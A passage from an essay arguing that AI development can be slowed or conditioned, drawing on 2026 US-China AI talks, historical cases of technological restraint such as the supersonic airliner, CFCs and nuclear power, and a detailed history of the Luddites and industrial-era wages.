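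A coordination problem of this kind does not make the technology inevitable. In the third game, the technology arrives only because of what the players decide, and a credible promise from each of them would be enough to prevent it. In the ordinary arms race, promises are not enough because each player gains by breaking them, but inspections or penalties could change the payoffs. Even if no player will stop alone in either game, they may be able to stop together.

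Racing can also be a mistake when the rival is certain to continue. In a more detailed model of Grace's, an opponent puts everything into speed, and unsafe AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and the same chance of locking in a mediocre future. Half of any safety work you do carries over to the opponent. Your best strategy in this model is to put all your effort into safety and give up any chance of winning, because the opponent will then build something much safer. Grace doesn't think her models are very good, and this one depends heavily on the opponent using your research. She later suggested, in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023), that the winner may be the AI itself, a possibility the usual comparison with weapons also leaves out.

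### Would the rivals stop?

Governments and companies gave some evidence on this in 2026. In May, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the meeting produced no major breakthroughs.

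Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. But the next day Trump said that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that they wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, and that neither side would launch a major operation without a human involved.

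This counts against the strongest form of the race argument, in which rivals never accept limits on anything that gives them an advantage. The limit is modest, however, because it applies to the use of AI in war and lets both countries go on building more capable systems. As Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how the limit will work, and it is hard to see how one army could check that a human had approved another's strike. Bessent also said American labs had to keep their lead, as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

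Earlier the same week, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. These controls make sense only if governments can change when a rival gets advanced AI, so officials who defend them cannot consistently hold premise 2. The controls may not work. Abiri cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no sign that export controls had hindered innovation, and he thinks shortages pushed Chinese developers to do more with less. But the study measured research spending and patents, which can rise while chips remain scarce. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind in making its own advanced chips.

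Chinese statements are just as mixed. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. As jacquesthibs notes, the article does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". Beijing has been willing to regulate, though. According to Abiri, in 2023 it dropped a plan to license all generative AI services but kept security assessments and required companies to register their algorithms. So China is not the unregulated rival that some versions of the race argument assume. But dropping the licensing plan suggests that Chinese officials also worry about falling behind.

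Talk of an AI race can help cause one if each side builds because it expects the other to, which Fisher and Severini describe as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Abiri argues that the idea of a race makes both governments wary of binding limits, and that the international agreements of 2023 were weak for this reason. The declaration from the Bletchley Park summit in Britain bound its signatories only to meet again. Suspicion can also discourage talks. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators interpreted American interest in AI talks as a sign that Washington feared Beijing was gaining an advantage. Those comments would have given any American official who read them a reason not to propose talks again.

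Companies reason in the same way. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said his colleagues understood the danger but had locked themselves into a race because they did not trust other laboratories to act responsibly. His account appears in a Chinese magazine article, 笛苇 (2026), *“拔掉插头也没用”，AI吓跑工程师* (roughly, "Pulling the plug won't help: AI scares off engineers"). Four days after Coxon announced his departure, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that developers must slow the growth of AI's capabilities. In 2023 Amodei had told Congress that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported slowing down, and Altman said he could pause training if necessary.

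These statements undermine the claim that no competitor would consider stopping. They are much weaker evidence that any competitor would actually stop, since each executive could sincerely favor slowing down only if the others do too. Competition also has causes other than people's beliefs about it. AI companies want customers, and Bessent said that Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. A government that stopped believing in the race would still have to deal with both.

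### Opposing what will happen anyway

Premise 3 fails even for technologies that nobody can stop, because opponents often want something other than stopping them. In 1960 the longshoremen's union on the US West Coast agreed to let employers bring in machinery for loading ships, after its work rules had held mechanization back for years. In return the employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. Britain's Workmen's Compensation Act of 1897 made employers in factories, mines and railways pay for many accidents at work without proof of negligence. The factories stayed open, but employers now bore more of the cost of injuries.

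Opponents of AI can seek similar terms, such as laws that make developers pay for the harm their systems do, a share of the gains for workers who lose their jobs, or limits on the burdens data centers place on their neighbors. Bernie Sanders, who agrees that AI is coming, makes a demand of this sort when he calls for a 32-hour week.

Opponents usually win such terms because they can cause delay, which gave the longshoremen something to bargain with. In the two-developer illustration, the faster company would need two years on average to succeed by itself. Critics who could halve its rate would make that four years, so it would have a good reason to bargain with them. Someone who announces in advance that resistance is pointless gives up that leverage. But critics who accept nothing short of a ban may get neither a ban nor compensation.

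The most sensible argument for premise 3 is that resistance also has downsides. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation of AI research to fail because voters and businesses like technological progress, and who thought the attempt would also lead AI researchers to see safety advocates as enemies or "Luddites". Grace answered that many researchers themselves think the risk is serious, so asking for caution is cooperating with them. She may have been too optimistic about the researchers who disagree, but Byrnes's objection concerns who should campaign and how, since people outside the AI safety community have no friendships with AI researchers to protect.

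Another way to resist is to build an alternative, as Drago argues people did with renewable energy. Governments and investors who worried about coal funded wind and solar power before either could compete, and both became cheap enough to challenge fossil fuels. He wants the same for AI that helps people do their jobs, and he thinks this is urgent because demand for such tools will be strongest while ordinary people still have wages to spend on them. The analogy has a weakness, because electricity from wind does the same work as electricity from coal, but an employer may not see a worker with a good AI assistant as a substitute for a machine that needs no worker. If Mechanize is right that full automation will always be cheaper, these tools would need subsidies or legal protection for as long as people wanted to keep them.

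Some people refuse to take part even when they expect their refusal to have no effect, because they do not want to share responsibility. Grace doubts the usual reply, that a conscientious person should stay because a replacement would probably care less. She thinks that if a system is going to have dangerous goals, the good intentions of whoever switches it on will matter very little, though she would still very much want to be in the room to try. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have begun to vest. By premise 2 his resignation should have changed nothing, and the company can certainly replace him. But his post drew 170 million views within about nine days, and Amodei published an essay soon enough afterward that 笛苇 treats it as a response. Amodei may have been planning to write it anyway.

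## Technologies that were stopped, slowed or given up

Two research projects have looked for useful technologies that governments or companies held back, which would be evidence against the claim that nobody can change when or how a technology arrives. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas described dozens of candidates in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the website Verfassungsblog, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and Japan's 250-year ban on firearms. By his count, governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. He has put his full list at about 160 cases, many of which still need investigation.

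Matthijs Maas concluded that governments hold back more often than their interests would predict, and more often than people at the time expected. Historians leave the weapons that nobody built to footnotes, and later readers tend to assume that those weapons would never have worked. In *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, a version he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Maas added that he did not yet think restraint was the right strategy for AI.

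*Technological restraint*, strictly defined, is a deliberate decision not to develop or use a technology that is feasible and has something to offer, or to do so more slowly. Much of the list does not meet this definition. Weavers, for example, apparently went five thousand years without the flying shuttle because nobody thought of it. Maas admits that motives are hard to separate, and that in some cases officials thought a technology would fail or cost too much.

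AI Impacts, the research group Grace co-founded, used a narrower test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature. Jeffrey Heninger then investigated nuclear power, geoengineering (here, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet), and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

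Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, concluded from Heninger's work that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. He also thought that individual scientists had a lot of influence early on. For example, the number of papers on geoengineering grew more than twentyfold in the two years after the climate scientist Paul Crutzen published one in 2006. Korzekwa was most unsure about who would have gained from the technologies. Covid vaccines, for instance, would have saved many more lives if they had arrived a month earlier, but Pfizer might not have earned any more from them.

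Neither project shows how often restraint succeeds, because each was a search for successes. Lists of simultaneous inventions have the opposite bias. A few sound cases still disprove the claim that useful technologies are never held back, but their relevance to AI depends on how strong the incentives to develop those technologies were.

### The American supersonic airliner

In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would develop a supersonic passenger plane, a day after Pan Am ordered the Concorde, which Britain and France were building. Johnson and Nixon kept the program going, Boeing won the design competition, and airlines ordered 122 planes, according to HistoryLink. Bell (1974) found in *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* that supporters had described the plane as necessary and inevitable progress for over a decade.

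Opposition to the American supersonic transport began with the sonic boom, which Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, considers the key to the opponents' victory. By 1970 opponents were also warning that the plane's exhaust might damage the ozone layer, and its cost had risen steeply. The Senate voted against the plane that December. The House did the same in March 1971, and NZPA-Reuter reported that the Senate then refused a further $134 million by 51 votes to 46. When the Nixon administration tried to revive the project in May, the Senate rejected it by 58 votes to 37, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971).

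Bell sent questionnaires about the American supersonic airliner to nearly 400 members of Congress. Among those who had switched to opposing it, more gave economic reasons than environmental ones, and he concluded that neither kind of opponent could have won alone. The members were answering three years after the vote and may have revised their reasons. But the government had spent nearly a billion dollars on the plane before one had flown, so it is easy to believe that cost mattered.

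The United States has gone without a supersonic airliner of its own for more than fifty years, though Congress withdrew only public money and private companies never took over the work. Air & Space's *Why We Don't Have an SST* describes a later attempt with NASA, which ended in 1998 after Boeing concluded that the plane could not be made as quiet and economical as the best ordinary jets, as it would need to be. In June 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed replacing a separate ban on civil supersonic flight over land with a noise standard, and AVweb's *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight* reports that the agency hopes to finish the rules by mid-2027.

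Britain and France went ahead with the Concorde, as the race argument would predict, but it did them little good. By Bell's figures, it burned about six times as much fuel per passenger-mile as a full Boeing 747. An editor at *The Economist* told Congress in 1970 that Britain would have quit years earlier because of the cost, had it not been bound by its treaty with France and faced losing prestige and 60,000 jobs. The United States lost little by dropping out, but mainly because a supersonic airliner turned out to be worth little.

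### Biological weapons

Armies wanted biological weapons during the Second World War and the early Cold War, and the United States had a large program until President Nixon ended it in 1969. His advisers considered the weapons slow and unpredictable, and the country already had nuclear weapons. American officials also did not want to popularize a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it included no system of inspections.

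The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. President Boris Yeltsin finally admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

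The Biological Weapons Convention failed to restrain the Soviet Union, the signatory that mattered most to the United States. Even so, the United States did not restart its own biological weapons program, and the Soviet program seems to have given Moscow no lasting advantage. The United States could hold back despite Soviet cheating because its nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. A government that feared falling behind in AI might have no comparable protection.

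### Inherited gene editing

In November 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. The girls could pass the changes on to their own children. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy.

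Through 2025, nobody had publicly reported the birth of another gene-edited child since the third from He Jiankui's experiment. But demand has been small, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead, and editing can introduce errors that the child would carry for life. Investors have begun to take an interest, and in 2025 an American startup called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether the procedure can be made safe. Enforcement is also less certain than He's conviction suggests, because he sought publicity, and a discreet clinic might escape notice for years.

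### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were useful and profitable, and by the 1970s manufacturers were putting them in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans worldwide. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the evidence. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve production, and they later agreed to end it.

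DuPont dropped its opposition to international limits on CFCs in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes and wanted its competitors to face the same rules. Governments agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out of the treaty, and rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. Public pressure probably helped too. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, guessed that protest raised the chance of national bans in the 1970s by 5 to 25 percentage points, but he spent only a few hours on each of his cases.

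The ban on CFCs has held, although there has been at least one violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they used air samples to trace the source to eastern China. The authorities cracked down and emissions fell. Secret CFC production can be detected from its emissions in the atmosphere, but a secret biological weapons laboratory ordinarily cannot be detected this way.

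### Nuclear power and the cost of refusing it

Countries gave up more by rejecting nuclear power than by dropping supersonic airliners. Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) compares France, which gets about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors, with countries that limited or abandoned nuclear power. Italy voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. In the United States, the regulator kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and by 2023 the country had almost stopped building new ones.

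Heninger estimates how many lives the United States lost by not building more reactors. The estimate supposes that reactors replaced coal for 20 percent of the country's electricity, or about 800 terawatt-hours a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, largely through air pollution, and nuclear power causes about 0.03, so the switch would save about 20,000 lives a year. Replacing natural gas instead would save about 2,000. The larger estimate is high for recent years, because coal's share of American electricity had fallen to about 20 percent by 2022, and reactors would have to replace all of it.

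Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011, which set off huge protests and strengthened the Green party. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data on power plants to estimate how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. By Heninger's account, they found that closing about half the reactors caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. It also added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, while the benefit of avoiding nuclear waste and accidents was about $0.2 billion. The death toll is a model's estimate and depends on how much coal power replaced the reactors' output, but even if the true number were half as large, the closures would look like a mistake. People who accuse critics of obstructing progress can fairly cite this case, because fear of nuclear power led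 Germany to accept a larger and less visible danger from air pollution.

The owners of the German plants also stood to lose a lot of money. Harrison notes that a 2010 law extending the plants' lives was expected to bring them around €73 billion in extra profits. Germany still closed its last reactor in April 2023, despite the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The American slowdown in nuclear construction is harder to interpret. Construction costs have risen in most countries since 1970, so regulators may not be the only cause. Korzekwa adds that builders who complete few plants never learn to build them cheaply, so restraint can create some of the high costs that seem to justify it. The slowdown may now be ending because of AI. Technology firms are among the main backers of an American nuclear revival because they need electricity for their data centers, according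 to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025).

### Comparing the five cases with AI

The ratings in this table are rough judgments.

| | Supersonic airliner (US) | Biological weapons | Inherited gene editing | CFCs | Nuclear power | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial incentive | Weak without subsidy | Very weak | Weak so far | Strong | Strong in some countries | Very strong |
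| Military incentive | Weak | Moderate | Very weak | Weak | Weak for electricity | Strong |
| Ease of detection | Easy | Hard | Hard | Easy | Easy | Fairly easy for large training runs, hard for copies |
| Substitutes | Ordinary jets | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Embryo screening | Other chemicals, after some years | Coal, gas, hydropower, now wind and solar | Narrower AI for some uses |
| Capable actors | Four governments | Many governments | Many laboratories | A modest number of chemical firms | Dozens of countries | Few at the frontier, many able to run a copied model |
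| Did it hold? | Yes | In the US, but not the Soviet Union | Largely, so far | Yes, with violations | In some countries | – |

AI has the strongest commercial incentive in the table. *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* (Jamison, 2026) describes companies racing to build data centers and using more electricity than ever before. Investors in AI can also expect returns sooner than investors in reactors. A reader of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* pointed out that a company can train and release an AI system within a year. The military incentive may reinforce itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) warns that if other countries see American AI as a threat to their survival, they may take extreme action to prevent it.

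Detection is the most hopeful row for supporters of a pause, at least for now. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, and that a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants development halted, but these facts make monitoring AI easier whatever the reason for doing it.

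Inspection would get harder over time because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the amount required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years for a training run of the same length. At the fastest, it would need fewer than 30 in two years. Inspectors would then have to search for something much smaller than a data center unless governments also restricted research into efficiency, which Barnett thinks they would have to do.

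Copies of a finished model are even harder to control. A finished model can run on a few chips, and the files of the largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett wants governments to prevent the training of dangerous models because nobody could convincingly prove to a rival that every copy had been deleted. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger argues more generally that regulators can prevent a technology's invention much more easily than its spread.

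Stopping or slowing AI is easier because few people could start a race. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that most frontier development takes place in the United States, so the American government could pause much of it alone for a short time. Chinese developers are close enough behind that a long pause would need their cooperation. Whether general-purpose AI has a substitute depends on what people want from it. A specialized system can help design a drug, but it would not satisfy a company that wants to replace its whole workforce.

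### Two ways to read the record

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that societies almost never contain technologies with many uses. The Ottoman Empire went without printing presses until 1727, and Japan shut out most foreign technology for centuries, but both eventually let the technology in. Harrison replies that these are long delays, and that even a short one might matter a great deal with AI. He also thinks Suleyman chose the wrong comparisons, because lone inventors and tinkerers developed many of those earlier technologies, whereas the most advanced AI comes from a handful of large companies, which governments can find and regulate.

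States have arguably rejected technologies despite commercial or military incentives to keep them. Germany gave up profitable reactors, and governments phased out CFCs worldwide. Sweden could have built nuclear weapons by the late 1950s but abandoned its program in 1968, partly because the public had turned against it and its leaders doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone.

Skeptics answer that no case combined all the incentives behind AI. One of Harrison's readers objected that none of the protest movements he studied had faced companies ready to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that policymakers had not considered any of those technologies uniquely important to competitiveness. Harrison replied by citing the German profits, but he agreed that AI was more strategically important than his examples. Maas, also cautious, thinks governments found it easier to drop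 technologies that took a long time to build and earned nothing in the meantime, that belonged to a single institution, or that the public disliked. AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next, and no single institution owns the field.

The skeptics are right about the incentives, and the five cases give little reason to expect a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI. They give much more reason to think governments can delay AI, set conditions on it or keep it out of particular uses, which refutes the claim that nothing anyone does will change when or how it arrives.

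How much restraint is enough depends on the danger. Italy could do without reactors while France built them, and Italians avoided living near one. A town that refuses a data center, or a country that bans AI from deciding who gets a loan, can likewise protect its own people whatever others do. But Korzekwa points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, restraining AI as successfully as governments have restrained nuclear power would not be enough, because one country or company that carried on could cause the disaster.

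## The Luddites and how their name became an insult

The Luddites had no legal power comparable to that of the legislators who stopped the American supersonic airliner and closed Germany's reactors. Fewer than one man in ten could vote, trade unions were illegal, and Parliament had turned down the workers' petitions. The army put down the risings within a few years, and people have cited the defeat ever since to show that resisting a technology is useless, stupid, or both.

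The Luddites belonged to several trades and did not all want the same thing. People who use their name as an insult usually miss this, and so do many who now defend them.

### Knitters, croppers and weavers

The trouble began in Nottinghamshire among the framework knitters, who made stockings on a hand-operated frame. They had used these frames for about two hundred years, but objected to how some employers were now using them. Binfield (2004), an English professor who edited the Luddites' writings, explains that some hosiers used extra-wide frames to make sheets of cheap fabric, which workers cut up and sewed into shoddy stockings. Some also hired "colts", workers who had not finished the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. Both practices pushed down wages, and the knitters thought the bad stockings were ruining the trade's reputation.

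In February 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold broke into workshops and removed the jack wires from the frames, disabling the machines without wrecking them. The historian Griffin's review, *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, recounts that they left the wires in local churches as hostages. They demanded fair prices, apprenticed labor, an end to cut-up stockings, and payment in cash instead of goods. On March 11, after magistrates broke up a protest in Nottingham, a crowd went to Arnold and smashed about 60 frames. A public meeting two weeks later condemned the attacks but agreed to put piece rates back up.

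The peace lasted until the autumn, when trade got worse and more employers turned to wide frames. In November a group of men forced their way into a hosier's house at Bulwell, despite gunfire that killed one of them. They destroyed the furniture and every wide frame in the building but left the standard frames alone. Later that winter attackers also broke some standard frames whose owners were paying reduced rates or employing women.

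The croppers of Yorkshire objected more directly to machinery. They finished woolen cloth by raising the nap and then cutting it smooth with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds. A gig mill could raise the nap and a shearing frame could cut it, and neither needed a cropper's skill. From February 1812, croppers around Huddersfield smashed shearing frames, and by April most owners outside the largest mills had either lost their frames or disabled them. The Luddites then attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, but the defenders drove them off and killed two. Soon afterward George Mellor and several others ambushed and murdered William Horsfall, a mill owner who had reportedly promised to ride up to his saddle in Luddite blood. Many Yorkshire Luddites then raided houses for guns.

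In Lancashire and Cheshire the main target was the steam-powered loom, which threatened handloom weavers. These looms stood in large factories, so the attackers came in crowds, often during food riots. In April 1812, Stockport spinners joined carters and coal miners in a food riot at Macclesfield, and the next day the same people attacked a steam-powered factory at Edgley and broke its looms. That month another crowd burned down a mill at Westhoughton, near Bolton. Binfield also found documents showing that some Luddites around Manchester were defending the spinning trade, and he thinks the motives of the artisans, radicals and hungry people who took part are hard to separate.

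### The letters, and the government's answer

Workers in all three regions signed letters as Ned Ludd, General Ludd or King Ludd. Griffin traces the name to a man who broke stocking frames in Leicester in 1779, but Binfield says in NPR's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* that there is no evidence the man existed.

Binfield's *Writings of the Luddites* collects their letters, poems, songs, petitions and proclamations. Some of the demands are precise. In January 1812 the framework knitters declared that a charter from Charles II entitled them to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods. Their listed targets included frames whose owners ignored the rates agreed in 1809 and 1810 or paid workers in anything but coin. A Yorkshire letter that March went much further. The writer told a Mr. Smith to take down his shearing frames or at least 300 men would come and do it, and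 said the Luddites would keep fighting until the House of Commons put down all "Machinery hurtful to Commonality", meaning harmful to the common people.

Other documents were plain threats. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, dated December 23, 1811, threatens death to anyone who informs on frame-breakers and to any constable who makes inquiries. In *The machine breakers*, the historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) notes that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, though plenty of small masters must have known who had broken their frames. He took this as a sign of sympathy, but fear probably also kept people quiet.

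The government sent 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808 to fight Napoleon's army. In March 1812 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years' transportation to death. Lord Byron opposed the bill in the House of Lords, arguing that only "absolute want" could have driven honest workers to such acts. The following January a special court at York tried about sixty men. Seventeen were hanged, three for Horsfall's murder and most of the others for the attack on Cartwright's mill or for robbing houses. At Lancaster the courts acquitted dozens of accused Luddites, but four people were hanged for burning the Westhoughton mill.

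Repression was only part of the reason the attacks stopped. Binfield also credits some concessions on wages and the use of machines, a fall in food prices, and the government's lifting of the Orders in Council, wartime trade restrictions that had closed foreign markets to British cloth. He infers that machinery was not the main cause of the workers' anger. That is convincing for the knitters, who went back to breaking frames in 1814 and 1816 when conditions were bad, but less so for the croppers, because cheaper food did not remove the threat they faced from the shearing frame.

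### What the Luddites wanted

Hobsbawm was writing against historians who sympathized with the machine-breakers but thought mechanization had been bound to win and resistance had been pointless. He agreed that workers could not have stopped industrial capitalism, but he thought the assumption of inevitability had kept historians from noticing that machine-breaking was often a way to win a wage dispute. He called it "collective bargaining by riot".

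Breaking frames made sense in the knitters' situation. They worked in small groups in scattered villages, had no strike fund, and mostly rented their frames from their employers. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham explained that knitters could stop working for one firm, J. and George Ray, because most of its men owned their frames. Firms that rented out frames had much more control over their workers, and he thought destroying the frames was the most effective way to put pressure on those firms. Breaking machines had also worked before. Miners in Northumberland who burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s won a sizable raise, and those who smashed machines in 1765 won the right to choose a new employer when their annual contracts ended.

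Hobsbawm accepted that some workers hated new machines, but he thought their hostility was selective and weaker than in legend. Printers, for example, put up little resistance to power presses after 1815 because the presses did not threaten their position. Lancashire rioters of 1778 to 1780 destroyed large spinning jennies, which only a factory could use, and spared those with twenty-four spindles or fewer.

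E. P. Thompson put more weight on politics in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), in which he set out to rescue people like the Luddites from "the enormous condescension of posterity". English law had regulated apprenticeship for centuries and restricted machinery in some trades. The gig mill, for instance, had been illegal since the reign of Edward VI. Workers petitioned Parliament to enforce these laws, but in 1809 it instead repealed the ban on hiring unapprenticed workers in the woolen trades. Thompson saw Luddism as the moment when the government imposed free-market economics against working people's "will and conscience". He also suspected that a revolutionary underground was behind the oaths and arms raids. Malcolm Thomis disputed this in *The Luddites* (1970), and much of the evidence for it comes from spies, who had reason to send their employers alarming reports.

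Adrian Randall's work on the woolen trades, including *Before the Luddites* (1991), provides the most useful comparison. The scribbling engine, which prepared wool for spinning, met some early opposition in Yorkshire and then spread without much trouble, but workers in the West of England fought it for years. In Yorkshire, scribbling was one of several jobs that journeymen did in a small clothier's workshop, so the machine saved them labor. In the West, scribbling was the whole livelihood of specialists who worked for wealthy clothiers. Whether the machine helped workers or ruined them therefore depended on who owned it and what other work they did.

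These historians have refuted the idea that the Luddites feared machines as such, but people who repeat their conclusion often simplify it. The knitters objected to the misuse of a familiar machine, while the croppers wanted the shearing frame removed from their trade altogether, even if they did not object to the steam engine.

### Wages while the machines spread

The croppers were right about what would happen to them. Thompson cites an 1817 count of 3,378 Yorkshire shearmen, of whom 1,170 had no work and another 1,445 had only part-time work.

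Handloom weavers were a much larger group, and they lost most of their income. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that their average weekly earnings fell from £1 in 1806 to just over 8 shillings in 1820, while factory workers' pay hardly changed. Adjusted for prices, the weavers' earnings more than halved. A parliamentary committee found that a weaver's weekly income could buy an average of 281 pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat at the turn of the century, but only 103 pounds from 1818 to 1825.

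The economists Acemoglu and Johnson blame much of this on the power loom, but piece rates were already falling soon after 1800, before power looms were common. In 1813 Britain had about 2,400 power looms and 212,000 handloom weavers, and the early machines were hardly faster than a person. Weaving was also easy to learn, and thousands of people had taken it up during the boom of the 1780s and 1790s. Overcrowding and the war probably did more than machinery to impoverish the weavers who rioted in 1812. But there were 14,150 power looms by 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833, when one boy minding two of them could do up to fifteen times the work of a weaver at home. The Lancashire Luddites were probably wrong about the main cause of their poverty in 1812 but right about the harm power looms would later do them.

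Spinners had fared much better a generation earlier. Machines took their work in the 1770s and 1780s, but cheap yarn created so many jobs in weaving that protests soon died down. Economists at the time concluded that new machinery would always do this little harm. David Ricardo, the most influential of them, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor, but two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* saying he had changed his mind.

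Critics of the Luddites can point out that the economy eventually recovered. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) reviews two centuries of fears about machinery. In a summary of that work, Mokyr and colleagues conclude that living standards rose and the predicted calamities mostly did not happen. Few economic historians would disagree about the long run, but Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth acknowledge in the paper that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

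Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, measured the delay. Between 1780 and 1840, output per British worker rose 46 percent and the average real wage 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90 percent and the real wage 123 percent. In Allen's model, new technology made investment more profitable, so income shifted to the owners of capital, who invested much of it in more machines. Wages began to keep pace only once there was enough capital for the new technology. A weaver who was 25 in 1812 would have been 53 by the time average wages took off. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, extended the comparison over four centuries and again found a flat average wage and rising inequality from 1770 to 1840.

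Gregory Clark disputes this account. He believes that wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen's figures show, so that workers were the main winners, though Allen finds his data unconvincing. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, raises a harder objection. He agrees that what workers could buy with their pay lagged behind productivity, but finds that wages kept up fairly well with the prices of the goods workers produced, and that labor's share of national income changed little. If he is right, employers as a whole were not keeping the gains, and workers suffered mainly because the things they bought, such as food, had become expensive compared with the things they made. Crafts therefore advises economists to look elsewhere for an example of machines badly damaging labor's share.

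His argument weakens the case against machinery for workers in general, but not for the weavers, whose money wages collapsed. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey made the weavers central to *The Technology Trap* (2019), in which he argues that workers whom a machine replaces may have good reason to resist it even if it enriches their grandchildren. He also thinks industrialization went ahead in Britain partly because the government, unlike many earlier ones, sided with the owners of the machines.

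Hobsbawm had similarly observed that most of the public, and many employers, disliked the new machines, and that the pioneers prevailed because the government backed them with soldiers and courts. The Luddites' defeat is therefore weak evidence that technology can't be stopped. The British government used the army in 1812 without waiting to see whether the machines would succeed on their own, though they might have done so if they were profitable enough, and other countries soon adopted them too.

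### The Swing riots of 1830 to 1832

The best statistical evidence on machines and unrest comes from a farm workers' uprising that took place nearly twenty years after the Luddites' and mostly in other parts of the country. In August 1830, workers in Kent began destroying threshing machines, which separate grain from husks. The protests spread across southern and eastern England under the name of another imaginary leader, Captain Swing.

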